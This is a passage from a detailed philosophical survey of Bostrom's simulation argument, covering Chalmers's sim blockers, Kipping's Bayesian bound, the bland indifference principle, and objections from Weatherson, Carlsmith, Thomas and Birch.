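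This repair works only if Ruth knows nothing else about herself that makes her more likely to be unsimulated. Bostrom and Kulczycki give a hypothetical example of such knowledge. Suppose civilisations always run their first ancestor simulations within a year of making their first one-megahertz processor, and shut down any simulation whose inhabitants fall behind this schedule. We don't know that this is true, but if we did, we could conclude that we are probably not in one of their simulations, because we made our first one-megahertz processor decades ago and have run no ancestor simulations.

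Both repairs also assume that the number of people is finite. In an infinite universe with infinitely many simulated and unsimulated people, the fraction who are simulated is undefined. In his FAQ, Bostrom proposes measuring the fraction inside a sphere around the computer that runs our simulation and letting the sphere grow without limit. This gives an answer if the fraction converges as the sphere expands.

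### How rare simulators would have to be

Someone who thinks we are not simulated and accepts a trillion as the value of N_I needs f_P × f_I to be below one in a trillion, so that unsimulated people outnumber simulated ones. If one posthuman civilisation in a hundred runs ancestor simulations, that means fewer than one civilisation in ten billion can become posthuman. A danger that destroyed 99.9% of civilisations at our level would not make the fraction nearly that small.

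In Bostrom's 2001 draft, a civilisation might fail to reach the posthuman stage by dying out early, by staying near our level of technology for a long time before dying out, or by collapsing for good into primitive societies. He thinks the most natural explanation for a universal failure would be a powerful technology that nearly all civilisations discover and that destroys nearly all of them. His example is a self-replicating microscopic machine that feeds on dirt and organic matter. He thinks we should expect our own chance of failing to match the general rate, unless we have evidence that we are unusually safe or endangered.

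Such extreme rates are necessary only if there are many civilisations. If there are a thousand at our level in the whole of reality, and each has a one-in-100,000 chance of becoming posthuman, there is about a 99% chance that none ever does. If ours is the only one, f_P is either zero or one, and our extinction before that stage would make it zero. So a person who believes that civilisations are very rare can reject the simulation hypothesis without believing in a universal law of self-destruction.

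The claim that almost no posthuman civilisation runs ancestor simulations faces a different difficulty, because f_I includes any civilisation in which a few wealthy members want to run them. Bostrom considers two ways the claim could still be true. Advanced civilisations might all conclude that it is wrong to create people who will suffer. But people today tend to think it good that humanity exists, and each civilisation would also have to enforce its ban on every member. Alternatively, posthumans might lose the desire to run simulations, because they know too much to learn anything from re-creating their ancestors and can get pleasure more efficiently from direct brain stimulation than from entertainment. Bostrom infers that, if the claim is true, posthuman societies must be very unlike ours, with no rich and independent individuals who have the full range of human desires and are free to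 act on them.

In *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, Harris argues that every civilisation would have a reason not to create simulations, because it would fear that doing so would get its own world shut down. Bostrom answers in his notes on the debate, *The Simulation Argument*, that most people like us could still be simulated if a tiny fraction of civilisations had other priorities or if individuals occasionally disobeyed.

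The numbers support this answer if the disobedient individuals have large enough computers. Suppose that a tenth of civilisations become posthuman, and that in one in a million of those a single person with a planet-sized computer runs a trillion ancestor simulations. The product is 0.1 × 0.000001 × 10^12 = 100,000, so 99.999% of people are simulated. Now suppose that the person has only a billion of Drexler's sugar cubes, enough to fill a large house. On the highest estimate for the brain, these would run about two human histories a year, or 2,000 in a thousand years. If every posthuman civilisation contained such a person, more than 99% of people would be simulated. If only one in a million of them did, about 0.02% would be. A civilisation could therefore tolerate dissenters and still prevent most of the simulations, provided that it controlled who used the largest computers.

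### Chalmers's version

Simulated people might not be numerous for several reasons. Bostrom includes some of these as options in his conclusion and rules out others by assumption. Chalmers, in the *Online Appendices for Reality+*, considers this division fairly arbitrary, since substrate independence, for instance, is as open to doubt as the survival of civilisations. He therefore groups all the obstacles as "sim blockers", in a longer list than Bostrom's, and concludes that either there are sim blockers or we are probably simulated.

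| Sim blocker | Its place in Bostrom's argument |
|---|---|
| Unsimulated beings die out before they create simulated people | f_P is close to zero |
| Unsimulated beings choose not to create simulated people | f_I is close to zero |
| Simulated people could not be intelligent | Bostrom does not discuss it separately |
| Simulated people could not be conscious | Bostrom assumes the opposite |
| Simulated people would need too much computing power | Bostrom's computing estimate excludes it |
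| Simulators create simulated people but avoid making them conscious | f_I is close to zero, if only simulations with conscious people count |
| Unsimulated beings with experiences like ours outnumber simulated ones | The formula leaves it out |
| We are the only humanlike unsimulated beings in the galaxy, and we never create simulated people | f_P or f_I is zero in the one case that matters |

Bostrom's formula counts unsimulated people only up to the posthuman stage, so it leaves out any later ones with experiences like ours. Later generations might re-enact human history with living organisms on planets made to resemble the Earth, or build robots whose experiences are like ours. Chalmers thinks one can reasonably reply that such projects would take more resources than simulations, but he regards this reply as a substantial extra assumption. He finds two other faults in the formula that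 matter less. Many people before the posthuman stage, such as those in the distant past, have experiences quite unlike ours, and many simulations would probably cover less than a civilisation's entire history. He expects correcting these faults to change the figures by a factor of a hundred or so, which would not undermine the argument if N_I is as large as Bostrom believes.

Chalmers also corrects the logic of Bostrom's abstract, which has "we are almost certainly living in a computer simulation" as its third option. Suppose that Ruth is 70% confident that there are sim blockers, and 99% confident that she is simulated if there are none. Her credence that she is simulated should be about 30%. If, unknown to her, there are no sim blockers, then the abstract's first two options are both false, but she is still right not to be almost certain that she is simulated. She should instead be almost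 certain of the whole statement "either there are sim blockers or we are simulated". The objection does not affect the conclusion of Bostrom's paper, where the third option concerns only the fraction of people who are simulated.

### Dividing credence among the options

The argument does not establish how likely each option is. Bostrom now declines to give a probability for the simulation hypothesis, though Harris reports that he put it at around 20% in an earlier paper. Chalmers puts it at 25%, which Godfrey-Smith considers large enough to affect practical decisions. Godfrey-Smith himself estimates the probability that conscious simulated people are possible and the probability that anybody would make enough of them, and the product of the two is less than 0.1%.

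Most of the disagreement arises because the estimate is a product of two probabilities. Someone who gives each of the two claims a 50% probability gets 25% for the hypothesis. Nobody has measured either probability, and people who differ by a factor of a hundred about the simulators' motives will differ by the same factor about the hypothesis.

New evidence could shift credence from one option to another. In Bostrom's example, discovering a danger that practically no civilisation can avoid on the way to advanced technology would make the simulation hypothesis less likely. If instead our own civilisation came close to technological maturity with no such danger in sight, the two options other than extinction before maturity would both become more likely.

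In *A Bayesian Approach to the Simulation Argument*, the astronomer David Kipping (2020) tries to calculate a limit on the probability that we are simulated. He objects that popular claims, such as Elon Musk's that the odds against our living in base reality are a billion to one, assume that somebody makes simulations. He combines Bostrom's first two options into one hypothesis, that nobody ever simulates conscious beings, and compares it with the hypothesis that a single base civilisation does, giving each a prior of one half. We would find ourselves in some reality under either hypothesis, so the fact that we exist does not favour one over the other, and both stay at one half.

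If nobody makes simulations, we are certainly in base reality. If the base civilisation does, and there are N simulated realities in all, Kipping treats each reality as equally likely to be ours, so the chance that ours is simulated is N/(N + 1). He also treats these two cases as equally likely, so the overall probability that we are simulated is half of N/(N + 1). This is 25% with one simulated reality, 45% with nine and just under 50% with a million, and it can never reach 50%. Kipping then takes into account that we have not made any such simulations ourselves, which hardly changes the result. If each simulating civilisation makes ten, for example, the probability is about 47%.

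The 50% ceiling comes from Kipping's prior of one half that somebody makes simulations. If he had kept Bostrom's three options apart and given each a third, the ceiling would have been about 33%. A person who was 90% sure that somebody makes simulations would get a ceiling of 90%. Kipping accepts that one half may be too generous, since a world with simulations is the more complex hypothesis. His model does show that no number of simulations can raise the probability that we are simulated above the probability that anybody makes simulations. Bostrom and Chalmers can agree with this, because neither claims that we are almost certainly simulated.

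Kipping's result changes drastically if humanity begins to run simulations with conscious inhabitants. That would rule out the hypothesis that nobody does so, and in his model we would then almost certainly be simulated. Bostrom wrote in 2003 that we would have to conclude the same. Harris disagrees, because simulators with limited resources might stop the people they simulate from running simulations of their own, and our success would then be evidence that we are not in a simulation of that kind. The disagreement is about how deeply simulations nest. Kipping assumes many levels, so base reality is only one of a huge number of places where people run simulations. If simulators allowed no nesting, base reality would be the only such place, and anyone who ran a simulation would know she was in base reality.

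## From "most people are simulated" to "I am probably simulated"

Bostrom's formula yields a fraction of people, and a fraction by itself implies nothing about Ruth in particular. To get from one to the other, Bostrom uses what he calls the bland indifference principle. Suppose that a fraction x of all people with human-type experiences are simulated, and that Ruth has no information that makes her own experiences more or less likely than other people's to be simulated ones. Then her credence that she is simulated should be x:

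Cr(SIM | f_sim = x) = x

Here Cr stands for credence, SIM for the claim that she is simulated, and the vertical bar for "given that". If she knew that 99% of people like her were simulated, she should be 99% confident that she was.

The principle limits how Ruth can divide her credence among Bostrom's three options. If her credence that at least one of the first two holds is 0.7, as in Chalmers's example of the sim blockers, her credence that she is simulated must be about 0.3. She cannot split that 0.3 into 0.25 for being unsimulated with a future full of ancestor simulations and 0.05 for being simulated. Bostrom ends his paper with the consequence that, unless we are living in a simulation now, our descendants will almost certainly never run an ancestor simulation.

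### Bostrom's three supports

The principle is easiest to accept when all the minds have exactly the same experiences and information, because then Ruth has no way to tell herself apart from the others. The philosopher Adam Elga defended it for such cases in 2004. In his example, Dr. Evil learns on his moon base that somebody on Earth has made a perfect duplicate of him in a perfect replica of the base. Elga argued that Dr. Evil should be 50% confident that he is the duplicate. But most people in ancestor simulations would have different experiences from Ruth's, as her neighbours do. Bostrom holds that the principle covers them as well, and gives three reasons.

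One argument for this step is an analogy with genetics. Suppose that 30% of people carry a certain sequence in their "junk" DNA, and that the sequence has no noticeable effect and no known connection with any visible trait. Someone who hasn't had their DNA sequenced should be 30% confident that they carry it. Carriers and non-carriers have different experiences, but only because everyone's experiences differ, and the differences don't indicate who carries the sequence.

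Bostrom also points out that if almost everybody is simulated and everybody bets on being simulated, almost everybody wins. In his FAQ, he gives the same answer to the objection that we are an early generation and the simulated people do not exist yet, which the podcaster Joe Rogan pressed on him at length in 2019. We might be early, but if everyone with experiences like ours guessed that they were early, almost all of them would be wrong.

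The remaining support is an argument about limits. If 100% of people are simulated, Ruth can deduce that she is. As the share rises from 98% to 99%, 99.9% and 99.9999%, it would be odd for her credence to stay low and then jump to certainty only at 100%.

The bets and the limit both assume that people cannot tell which group they are in. Suppose that 99 people out of 100 wear blue jackets and Ruth can see that hers is red. If everyone bet that their own jacket was blue, 99 people would win, but Ruth should still bet on red. That remains true however close the share of blue jackets gets to 100%. Only the DNA analogy addresses whether Ruth's experiences are like the colour of her jacket, which she can see, or like a gene, which she can't, and it stipulates that they are like the gene.

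### Two troubles Bostrom wants to avoid

Philosophers distrust principles of indifference, and with reason. Suppose a factory makes cubes with sides of up to one foot, and you know nothing else about it. How likely is it that the next cube has a side of less than six inches? If you spread your credence evenly over lengths, the answer is 1/2. But such a cube has faces of less than a quarter of a square foot, so spreading your credence evenly over areas gives 1/4, and over volumes 1/8. Bertrand's paradox, which Bostrom mentions, is a similar puzzle about drawing a random line across a circle. Bostrom replies that his principle applies only to hypotheses about which person you are in a world whose population you already know, not to hypotheses about what the world is like. People, unlike lengths and areas, can be counted in only one way.

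The other trouble is the Doomsday argument that humanity will probably end sooner than we think, given our place in the order of births. Roughly 100 billion people have been born so far. If 200 billion will ever live, half of them are among the first 100 billion, but if 100 trillion will ever live, only one in a thousand is. So if you reason as though you were picked at random from everyone who will ever live, your early position favours the smaller total by 500 to 1. Many people think something must be wrong with this. Bostrom points out that the argument requires you to treat yourself as a random pick from all of history even though you know you live in the early twenty-first century. The bland principle applies only when you don't know which group you belong to.

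### Weatherson's objection

Weatherson (2003), in *Are You a Sim?*, accepts that most people like us are simulated but rejects the inference that we probably are. He notes that examples like the DNA sequence support Bostrom's principle only through the general rule that your credence that you have any property should equal the fraction of people who have it. He then looks for a version of this rule that is true and strong enough to yield Bostrom's conclusion.

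Applied to every property, the rule is plainly false. Ruth may know that few people like spaghetti westerns and still be sure that she does. Restricting the rule to properties that she does not know whether she has avoids this problem, but Weatherson gives a counterexample to the restricted rule. Last night Ruth stubbed her toe while watching baseball, drinking beer, listening to bootleg recordings and thinking about the simulation argument. Call a person a "suman" if she is either unsimulated and has had that experience, or simulated and has not. Almost nobody has had that experience, so almost all simulated people are sumans and almost all unsimulated people are not. If more than 90% of people are simulated, more than 85% are sumans.

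Ruth does not know whether she is simulated, so she does not know whether she is a suman either, and the repaired rule applies to both questions. Under that rule, she should be more than 90% confident that she is simulated and more than 85% confident that she is a suman. She should therefore be more than 75% confident that she is both. But a simulated suman never had the experience, so Ruth should be less than 25% confident that she had it, although she knows that she did.

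One might tighten the rule to exclude properties about which Ruth knows something more specific. The rule would then not apply to being a suman, because she knows that if she is a suman, she is one of the rare unsimulated sumans with the sore toe. But it would not apply to being simulated either, because she knows that if she is simulated, she is one of the rare simulated people with the sore toe. Weatherson argues that no purely formal restriction will separate the two properties, because each can be defined in terms of the other together with the experience. He takes the point from Nelson Goodman, who invented the colour "grue" (green if examined before a certain date, otherwise blue) to show that the evidence for "all emeralds are green" fits "all emeralds are grue" just as well.

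On the version Weatherson finds most plausible, Ruth's prior credence that she is simulated, before she has any evidence about herself, should match the fraction. Her credence should still match it today only if everything she has learned since is, taken together, irrelevant to whether she is simulated. Weatherson gives several reasons to doubt that it is. Each item of her evidence might be irrelevant by itself without the whole being so, just as the result of one coin toss doesn't tell you whether two tosses match, but both results together do. And having no reason to think an experience more likely in base reality than in a simulation does not give us a reason to think it equally likely in both.

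His most radical doubt is about Bostrom's assumption that if two people's experiences are alike, so is their evidence. Timothy Williamson holds that someone who sees a dagger has different evidence from someone who hallucinates one, even if the second person cannot tell. On a view like that, Ruth's evidence includes the fact that she sees a cup, while a simulated person has only the fact that she seems to see one. W. V. Quine took evidence to be the stimulation of our sense organs. Simulated people have no eyes, so if Ruth's evidence includes the fact that light is striking hers, she can be certain that she is not simulated.

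In *Philosophy in the Newspapers*, a 2004 blog post, Weatherson defends this with a comparison. After four martinis you cannot tell that you are less steady than you were after two, but after two you may still be able to tell that you can manage the stairs. Similarly, even if simulated people cannot recognise their situation, unsimulated people may be able to recognise theirs. In the comments he adds that he is entitled to assume he is unsimulated, because he is objecting to an argument, not trying to convert a sceptic. In the 2003 paper he concludes only that a person can be confident she is unsimulated, while knowing that most people like her are simulated, without breaking any rule of reasoning.

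Bostrom replied in 2005. In *The Simulation Argument*, his notes on the debate, he complains that Weatherson misread the principle, gave no sound argument against the correct reading, and ignored the three supports. He seems to be right about the sumans. He restricted the principle to people who have no information bearing on which minds are simulated. Ruth's sore toe bears on whether she is a suman, since it is part of the definition, but nobody has suggested why simulated people would stub their toes more or less often than others. Bostrom cannot turn this judgement of relevance into a formal rule, but few such judgements can be formalised.

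He does not need Ruth's evidence to be completely irrelevant either. If there are 99 simulated people for every unsimulated one, her evidence would have to be 99 times as likely in base reality as in a simulation to bring her to even odds. With a million simulated people for every unsimulated one, it would have to be a million times as likely. Differences in how often people stub their toes are not that large.

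Weatherson's claim about evidence is harder to answer, because evidence that no simulated person could have would outweigh any number of simulated people. Thomas (2021), in *Simulation Expectation*, reports two replies. Bostrom and Chalmers both argued that people in a sufficiently rich simulation do have eyes, so unsimulated people are not the only ones who have them. Bostrom also argued that where most people are simulated, "illusions are ubiquitous", and that someone who knows this can no longer rely on how things look. A drinker who learns that almost every glass at the party has been spiked has reason to distrust her balance, even if her own glass was not spiked. Weatherson could insist that she is steady and can feel that she is. The disagreement is then about whether reliable perception still gives you knowledge once you have learned that most people with similar impressions are mistaken.

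### Rooms, squids, bookshelves and buttons

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who examined the argument in 2022, uses a series of imaginary cases to ask which differences in experience should matter. In the simplest, Ruth wakes in a white room with the number 3 on her hand. A sign tells her that someone has created nine simulated people and one unsimulated person, put them all in white rooms with identical signs, and written a different number from 1 to 10, drawn from a hat, on each person's hand. If she believes the sign, she should be about 90% confident that she is simulated. Each of the ten has a different number and so a different experience, but this gives her no reason to be less confident. Carlsmith adds that she need not settle on exactly 90%. It is enough that she would be unreasonable to feel sure that she was the unsimulated person.

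In another room, the sign says that the nine simulated people are squids with tentacles and that the unsimulated one is human. Ruth sees that she has human hands. If she believes the sign, her credence that she is simulated should be about zero.

Carlsmith thinks that our actual situation, as most people picture it, resembles the room with the squids. Suppose Ruth draws a map of everything she believes to exist. She starts with herself and the particular books on her shelf, and works outwards to her city, the Earth and the future, including the ancestor simulations that her descendants will run. The contents of her bookshelf will be lost to history, and no simulated person will ever own exactly those books. She can therefore mark every simulation on the map "does not contain this bookshelf". When she looks for herself on the map, she finds only one person with her books, and that person is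 unsimulated.

This looks like a trick, and another case shows why. Ruth is now a scientist who has built a scanner into a white room. If someone who isn't simulated presses the red button there, nine simulated people will come to exist whose experiences exactly match that person's in the room, including the sight of the button. If a simulated person presses it, nothing happens. Ruth walks in, intending to press it. The map doesn't help her here, because it contains ten people with exactly her present experiences, and a 90% chance that she is simulated again seems about right. She could protest that the simulations will run on the laptops next door, that she is here and not there, and that she cannot be one of the people she is about to create. But all nine simulated scientists will think the same thing, and they will be wrong.

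Now suppose that the scanner copies everything except the random specks of light that people see when they look at a blank wall, so each simulated scientist sees specks of her own. Ruth notices a speck near the top of her visual field. If she can conclude that she is unsimulated because the people she is about to create will not see that speck, then a note from a student saying that the scanner now copies specks too should raise her credence that she is simulated from nearly zero to 90%. Carlsmith finds that absurd. Yet the speck plays the same part in the argument as the bookshelf, and the bookshelf seems to play the same part as human hands in a world whose only simulations will contain squids. He concludes that we should treat these cases alike, and that Bostrom's principle, which counts only people with "human-type experiences", gives no reason for drawing the line where it does.

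### Two ways of running the argument

Carlsmith separates two forms of reasoning that people tend to mix. His Type 1 argument starts from Ruth's ordinary picture of the world and is meant to show that she does not know where she is in it. This works when she is about to press a button that makes exact copies of her, but it fails when the picture contains only one person with her books. It would then work only if she forgot about the books while remembering everything she has learned about computers, and that selective scepticism needs some justification.

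A Type 2 argument challenges the picture itself. Carlsmith imagines that before Ruth is born, a guardian angel tells her that the world will contain one unsimulated twenty-first century and nine simulated ones. The angel shows her a photograph of a bookshelf that will appear in exactly one of the ten. Nothing about the books suggests whether that century is simulated, so Ruth should regard all ten as equally likely. Then she is born, forgets the conversation, sees the bookshelf, and assumes that it is in the unsimulated century. But she would have seen the same books whichever century contained the shelf, so seeing them is no evidence that the century is unsimulated. For every 1% of credence she gives to the shelf being in the unsimulated century, she should give 9% to its being in a simulated one. If she gives the first possibility 5%, she must give the second 45%.

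This version reaches the same constraint as Bostrom's, but from how likely various worlds were before Ruth had seen anything. Carlsmith prefers it because it explains why Ruth may not appeal to her books or the specks, without asking her to pretend that she hasn't seen them. It also has a consequence that is harder to see in the usual version. Suppose our descendants will simulate only squids, who will believe that they are going to simulate some other animal. There could also be a world in which some other animal simulates humans who believe that they are going to simulate squids. If the two worlds were equally likely at the start, a law against simulating humans would do little to reassure us that we aren't simulated. Bob's squid room is different because the simulated squids there read a true sign, and the story includes no simulated humans.

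The gain has a drawback. Bostrom avoided the cube factory by being indifferent only between people within a single world. Carlsmith's angel asks Ruth to be indifferent between similar worlds, and which worlds count as similar depends on how one describes them, so the cube factory's difficulty can return. Carlsmith admits that judging similarity takes some taste. Suppose our descendants plan to simulate only people who are much happier than we are. Ruth would have to ask how likely it is that we are ourselves the happier, simulated people and that our simulators are more miserable than we are. To answer, she would need a prior view about how happy people tend to be.

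Large numbers create another difficulty. If Ruth thinks the world where humans simulate squids is ten times as likely as each alternative, but a thousand planets of simulated people are at stake, the alternatives together are still a hundred times as likely. Carlsmith gives an extreme case in which all the evidence is against simulations: they seem hopelessly expensive, every government has banned them, and an asteroid is about to destroy the Earth. Some vast civilisation might nevertheless be simulating a trillion trillion planets on which simulations look impossible. Similar reasoning would lead Ruth to conclude that she lives on one of them, unless she thinks such a civilisation is more than a trillion trillion times less likely than the plain reading of her evidence. Neither Bostrom's facts about computing power nor any discovery about computers could then make much difference. One can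 block this reasoning by comparing only worlds that contain the same number of people, as the usual simulation argument does. Carlsmith accepts that this restriction is possible but worries that it merely hides the problem, so he remains wary of Type 2 arguments.

### Thomas's expected ratio

Bostrom's reasoning leads to the simulation hypothesis only for someone who thinks that simulated people greatly outnumber unsimulated ones, and Bostrom himself is not confident that they do. Teruji Thomas argues that a much weaker premise is enough, namely that if I am unsimulated, the expected ratio of simulated to unsimulated people is high. The expected ratio is the average of the possible ratios, weighted by their probabilities. It can be high even if the actual ratio is very probably zero, just as a lottery ticket that will almost certainly win nothing can have an expected value of ten pounds.

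In Thomas's example, Ruth assumes for the moment that she is unsimulated. On that assumption, she thinks there is a 0.9 chance that there are no simulated people like her and a 0.1 chance that there are 100 for every unsimulated one. The expected ratio is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 100 = 10. Thomas then drops the assumption and compares three possibilities:

| Possibility | Relative weight | Probability |
|---|---|---|
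| There are no simulated people, and Ruth is unsimulated | 9 | 8.2% |
| There are 100 for every unsimulated person, and Ruth is unsimulated | 1 | 0.9% |
| There are 100 for every unsimulated person, and Ruth is simulated | 100 | 90.9% |

The first two weights are in the ratio 9 to 1 because those are the odds Ruth gave. The last two are in the ratio 1 to 100 because of the indifference principle, which Thomas calls calibration. By this principle, if there are 100 simulated people for every unsimulated one, the odds that she is simulated are 100 to 1. The two unsimulated weights, 9 and 1, add up to 10, so her overall odds of being simulated are 100 to 10, or 10 to 1. This equals the expected ratio.

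The same steps work for any set of ratios. For each possible ratio r, the probability that the ratio is r and Ruth is simulated equals r times the probability that the ratio is r and she is unsimulated. Add these up over every value of r and divide by the probability that she is unsimulated, and the result is

odds that Ruth is simulated ≥ expected ratio, given that she is unsimulated

The sign is "at least" because she might also live in a world where everybody like her is simulated, and the ratio has no finite value there. Thomas assumes that he is counting finitely many people.

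Because of the inequality, even a small chance of a very large number of simulated people can make it likely that one is simulated. If Ruth thinks that, supposing she is unsimulated, there is a one-in-a-million chance that a trillion simulated people exist for each unsimulated one, then the expected ratio is a million to one. The odds that she is simulated are also a million to one. In the version published in *Erkenntnis*, Thomas (2024) explains why he conditions on being unsimulated. If Ruth is simulated, what she knows about computers and governments may be little evidence about the level where the simulators live. If she is unsimulated, it is evidence about base reality, and she can use it in the ordinary way to estimate what our descendants might do.

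### Whom to count

Thomas still has to say which people to count in the ratio. His reference class is the people who live on minor variants of twenty-first-century Earth, though he could choose another, since the conclusion does not mention the class. But for the argument to work, the expected ratio within the class must be high, and the rest of what Ruth knows about herself must be more or less irrelevant to whether she is simulated.

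Thomas admits that these demands conflict. If the class contains only people with precisely Ruth's evidence, she has no other evidence that could be relevant, but the class may contain no simulated people. If it contains nearly everyone who has ever lived, simulated people may be plentiful, but the description leaves out much of what she knows about herself. He gives the example of the universe, which we ordinarily suppose we know to be more than ten billion years old, enormous and mostly lifeless. Few simulators would bother to produce such a universe when they could make a small inhabited region look like part of one. If the reference class includes only people in a universe that really is vast and mostly lifeless, it excludes most simulated people. If it also includes people in other universes, Ruth has further evidence that she is unsimulated.

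Thomas suggests several ways out. Ruth's evidence might consist only of how things appear, in which case the universe appears vast both to her and to the simulated people. Or she might be unable to know that the universe is vast, because the other facts she has make it likely that she is simulated and that the appearance is misleading. Thomas does not favour the view that evidence is only appearance. He finds the second answer defensible but has no compelling argument for it. As a fallback, he concedes that if Ruth is unsimulated, her evidence may support confidence that she is unsimulated, but holds that it might still be reasonable for her not to be confident. The problem is a version of Weatherson's objection, with evidence about galaxies in place of evidence about cups and eyes. Thomas notes that the classic argument faces it in much the same form.

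The choice of reference class also affects what people should conclude from how unusual their lives are. Bostrom suggests in his FAQ that if simulators prefer to simulate outstanding individuals and leave the crowd unconscious, someone like Elon Musk has extra reason to think he is simulated. By the same logic, a dull life would be evidence against being simulated. Thomas answers that a dull person could easily belong to a whole-world simulation run for the sake of the interesting people. Carlsmith adds that fame can hardly matter once simulated people would greatly outnumber real ones. Suppose a president and a janitor are each 60% confident that something prevents most people like them from being simulated. If there would otherwise be a million simulated janitors for every real one, the janitor's credence that he is simulated is 39.99996%. The president's credence cannot exceed 40%, even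 with a trillion extra simulated presidents.

### What follows from running simulations ourselves

Bostrom wrote that if we ever ran ancestor simulations ourselves, we would have to conclude that we live in one, and Kipping's model gives the same result. Thomas denies that this must follow. A discovery raises the odds that Ruth is simulated only if she would have been more likely to make it as a simulated person than as an unsimulated one. Following a 2013 argument by the philosopher Peter Lewis, Thomas imagines that people in base reality create 100 simulated worlds, that the people in each of these create 100 more, and that the process stops there. If Ruth knows all this but not which world is hers, the odds that she is simulated are 10,100 to 1. Then she finds a laboratory full of simulated worlds. Only 100 of the 10,100 simulated worlds contain such a laboratory, and so does base reality,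 so the odds fall to 100 to 1.

If Ruth is unsure whether anybody makes simulations, however, finding the laboratory also removes that doubt, which raises her credence that she is simulated. Suppose she starts with 50% credence that nobody makes them and 50% in the arrangement of 10,101 worlds. Her credence that she is simulated then rises from about 50% to 99% when she finds the laboratory. The effect depends on what she believed beforehand. Thomas makes the same point in terms of the reference class. After the discovery, the relevant people are those whose worlds seem to contain simulations, and the expected ratio among them may be no higher than the ratio in the old class.

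### Which number to hold fixed

Carlsmith accepts the mathematics of the expected ratio but objects to how Thomas uses it. Before hearing these arguments, Ruth was sure that she was unsimulated and gave a 10% chance to our descendants' creating 100 simulated people for every unsimulated one. The indifference principle then requires her to give "there are many simulated people and I am not one of them" only a hundredth of the credence she gives "there are many and I am one". Thomas has her keep the 10% as her estimate for the case in which she is unsimulated, and add a large credence that she is simulated. But the principle gives her no reason to keep the 10%. She could instead decide that she had greatly overestimated the chance of a future with many simulated people in which she is unsimulated.

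The two responses give very different numbers. Suppose Ruth holds fixed an overall credence of 10% that the world contains 100 simulated people for every unsimulated one. She should then be about 9.9% confident that she is simulated, instead of 91%. Thomas's inequality still holds, but the chance that simulated people exist, on the assumption that she is unsimulated, is now about one in 900. The expected ratio is therefore 0.11, and the odds that she is simulated are 0.11 to 1. In Thomas's own example, the overall probability that simulated people exist is nearly 92%, even though it is only 10% on the assumption that one is unsimulated.

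To keep her lower credence when the possible ratio is a trillion to one instead of a hundred to one, Ruth must say that if she is unsimulated, the chance that our descendants will ever create so many simulated people is about one in nine trillion. Nothing she knows about engineering or politics would justify such confidence. Carlsmith calls this presumptuous too, but less so than being certain that she is simulated in a world where all the evidence is that simulations will never happen. Thomas can reply that ordinary evidence is the right basis for estimating what our descendants will do, and that Ruth is revising her estimate only to avoid an unwelcome conclusion about herself.

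## Whether the conclusion undermines its own evidence

The case for large numbers of simulated people rests on physics. Ruth reads physicists' findings on what limits a computer's speed and engineers' estimates of what a planet-sized machine could do. If she concludes that she is simulated, then these people were studying simulated matter. The computer that runs her world is in base reality, where matter may behave differently and powerful machines may be impossible to build. Her evidence may therefore have no bearing on base reality. Philosophers call an argument self-undermining if accepting its conclusion removes the reason for believing its premises.

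The charge that the conclusion undermines its own evidence is easily confused with two others, that the conclusion is inconsistent and that it is too far-fetched to believe. Suppose Ruth reads in an encyclopaedia that a forger has replaced nearly every copy with one full of invented entries. The claim is consistent, since there could be such a forger. But if the entry convinces her that her own copy is a forgery, she has to doubt the entry. Her belief is then unstable, because holding it takes away her grounds for it. Her sister may find no contradiction in the claim and reject it simply because she thinks forgery on that scale is too far-fetched.

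The simulation hypothesis is consistent. A program could contain a person, Ruth, whose beliefs about base reality are correct or mistaken, and neither description contradicts itself. (Hilary Putnam's argument that a brain in a vat could not truly say that it is one is a separate matter, because it concerns the meaning of words.) The dispute is about whether Ruth could infer the hypothesis from her evidence, and whether she could go on believing it afterwards.

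### Bostrom's reply by cases

In his FAQ, Bostrom answers that Ruth does not need to know whether her evidence is reliable, because one of his three options holds whether or not she is in a simulation. If she is in one, base reality permits simulations and contains at least one, and his third option is true. If she isn't, her evidence about computers describes base reality, and the original argument shows that at least one of the three options is probably true.

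The half of the reply that supposes Ruth is simulated works only because the FAQ words the third option as "we are almost certainly living in a computer simulation". In the 2003 paper, the third option is that almost all people with experiences like ours are simulated, which does not follow from Ruth's being simulated. Computation in base reality might be so inefficient that simulating her alone took a machine the size of a galaxy. The reply therefore supports four possibilities: Ruth is simulated, or almost no civilisations become posthuman, or almost no posthuman civilisations run ancestor simulations, or almost everyone like her is simulated.

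Carlsmith criticises the other half of Bostrom's reply, which assumes that we are not simulated and then applies an argument whose possible outcomes include our being simulated. But none of the credence Ruth gives to being unsimulated can end up as credence that she is simulated. Carlsmith allows that there are more sensible ways to reconstruct the reply, but thinks Bostrom's wording confuses the matter.

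Ruth can be certain that one of the four possibilities holds and still think it very unlikely that she is simulated. Suppose she gives 1% to being simulated, 69% to being unsimulated in a world where people run few simulations or none, and 30% to being one of the rare unsimulated people in a world full of simulated ones. Her 30% is unreasonable only if the bland indifference principle applies to her. So the reply by cases can rescue the argument only if Ruth may still use that principle after admitting that her evidence might mislead her.

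Chalmers makes a bolder reply in his online appendices. He reasons that if our evidence about computing power is badly misleading, we are probably simulated, because that is the most likely way for it to be so misleading. If it is not, he thinks the original argument leads to the same conclusion. Carlsmith objects to the first step because, once we distrust our evidence, we have many other explanations to consider, including evil demons, brains in vats, and a simple mistake about how much computation a simulated mind needs.

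### Birch's three claims

The philosopher Jonathan Birch turned the worry into an exact dilemma. Birch (2012), in *On the ‘Simulation Argument’ and Selective Scepticism*, argues that Bostrom relies on two claims that fit badly together, and that a third, which is very plausible, makes them contradict each other:

- Good Evidence: scientific evidence supports claims about the fundamental physical limits of computation.
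- Impoverished Evidence: my current evidence does not support any empirical claim that bears on whether I am simulated, such as the claim that I have two physically real human hands.
- Parity of Evidence: my access to the facts about my own physical make-up is at least as good as my access to the facts about the limits of computation.

Bostrom needs Good Evidence to argue that posthuman civilisations could run enormous numbers of simulations. He also needs Impoverished Evidence, because his indifference principle applies only to people whose only relevant evidence is the fraction of people who are simulated. If Ruth has good evidence about planet-sized computers, then by Parity of Evidence she has evidence at least as good about her own hand, which she can see and has used all her life. She therefore has good evidence that her hand is flesh in base reality, and Impoverished Evidence is false.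 Birch calls it selective scepticism to believe the physics while doubting the hand.

The simplest way out is to give up Impoverished Evidence, which Birch himself thinks is false. Ruth could still accept Bostrom's three options and learn something interesting about civilisations. But she would have evidence that she is unsimulated, so the fraction of people who are simulated would no longer determine her credence that she is simulated.

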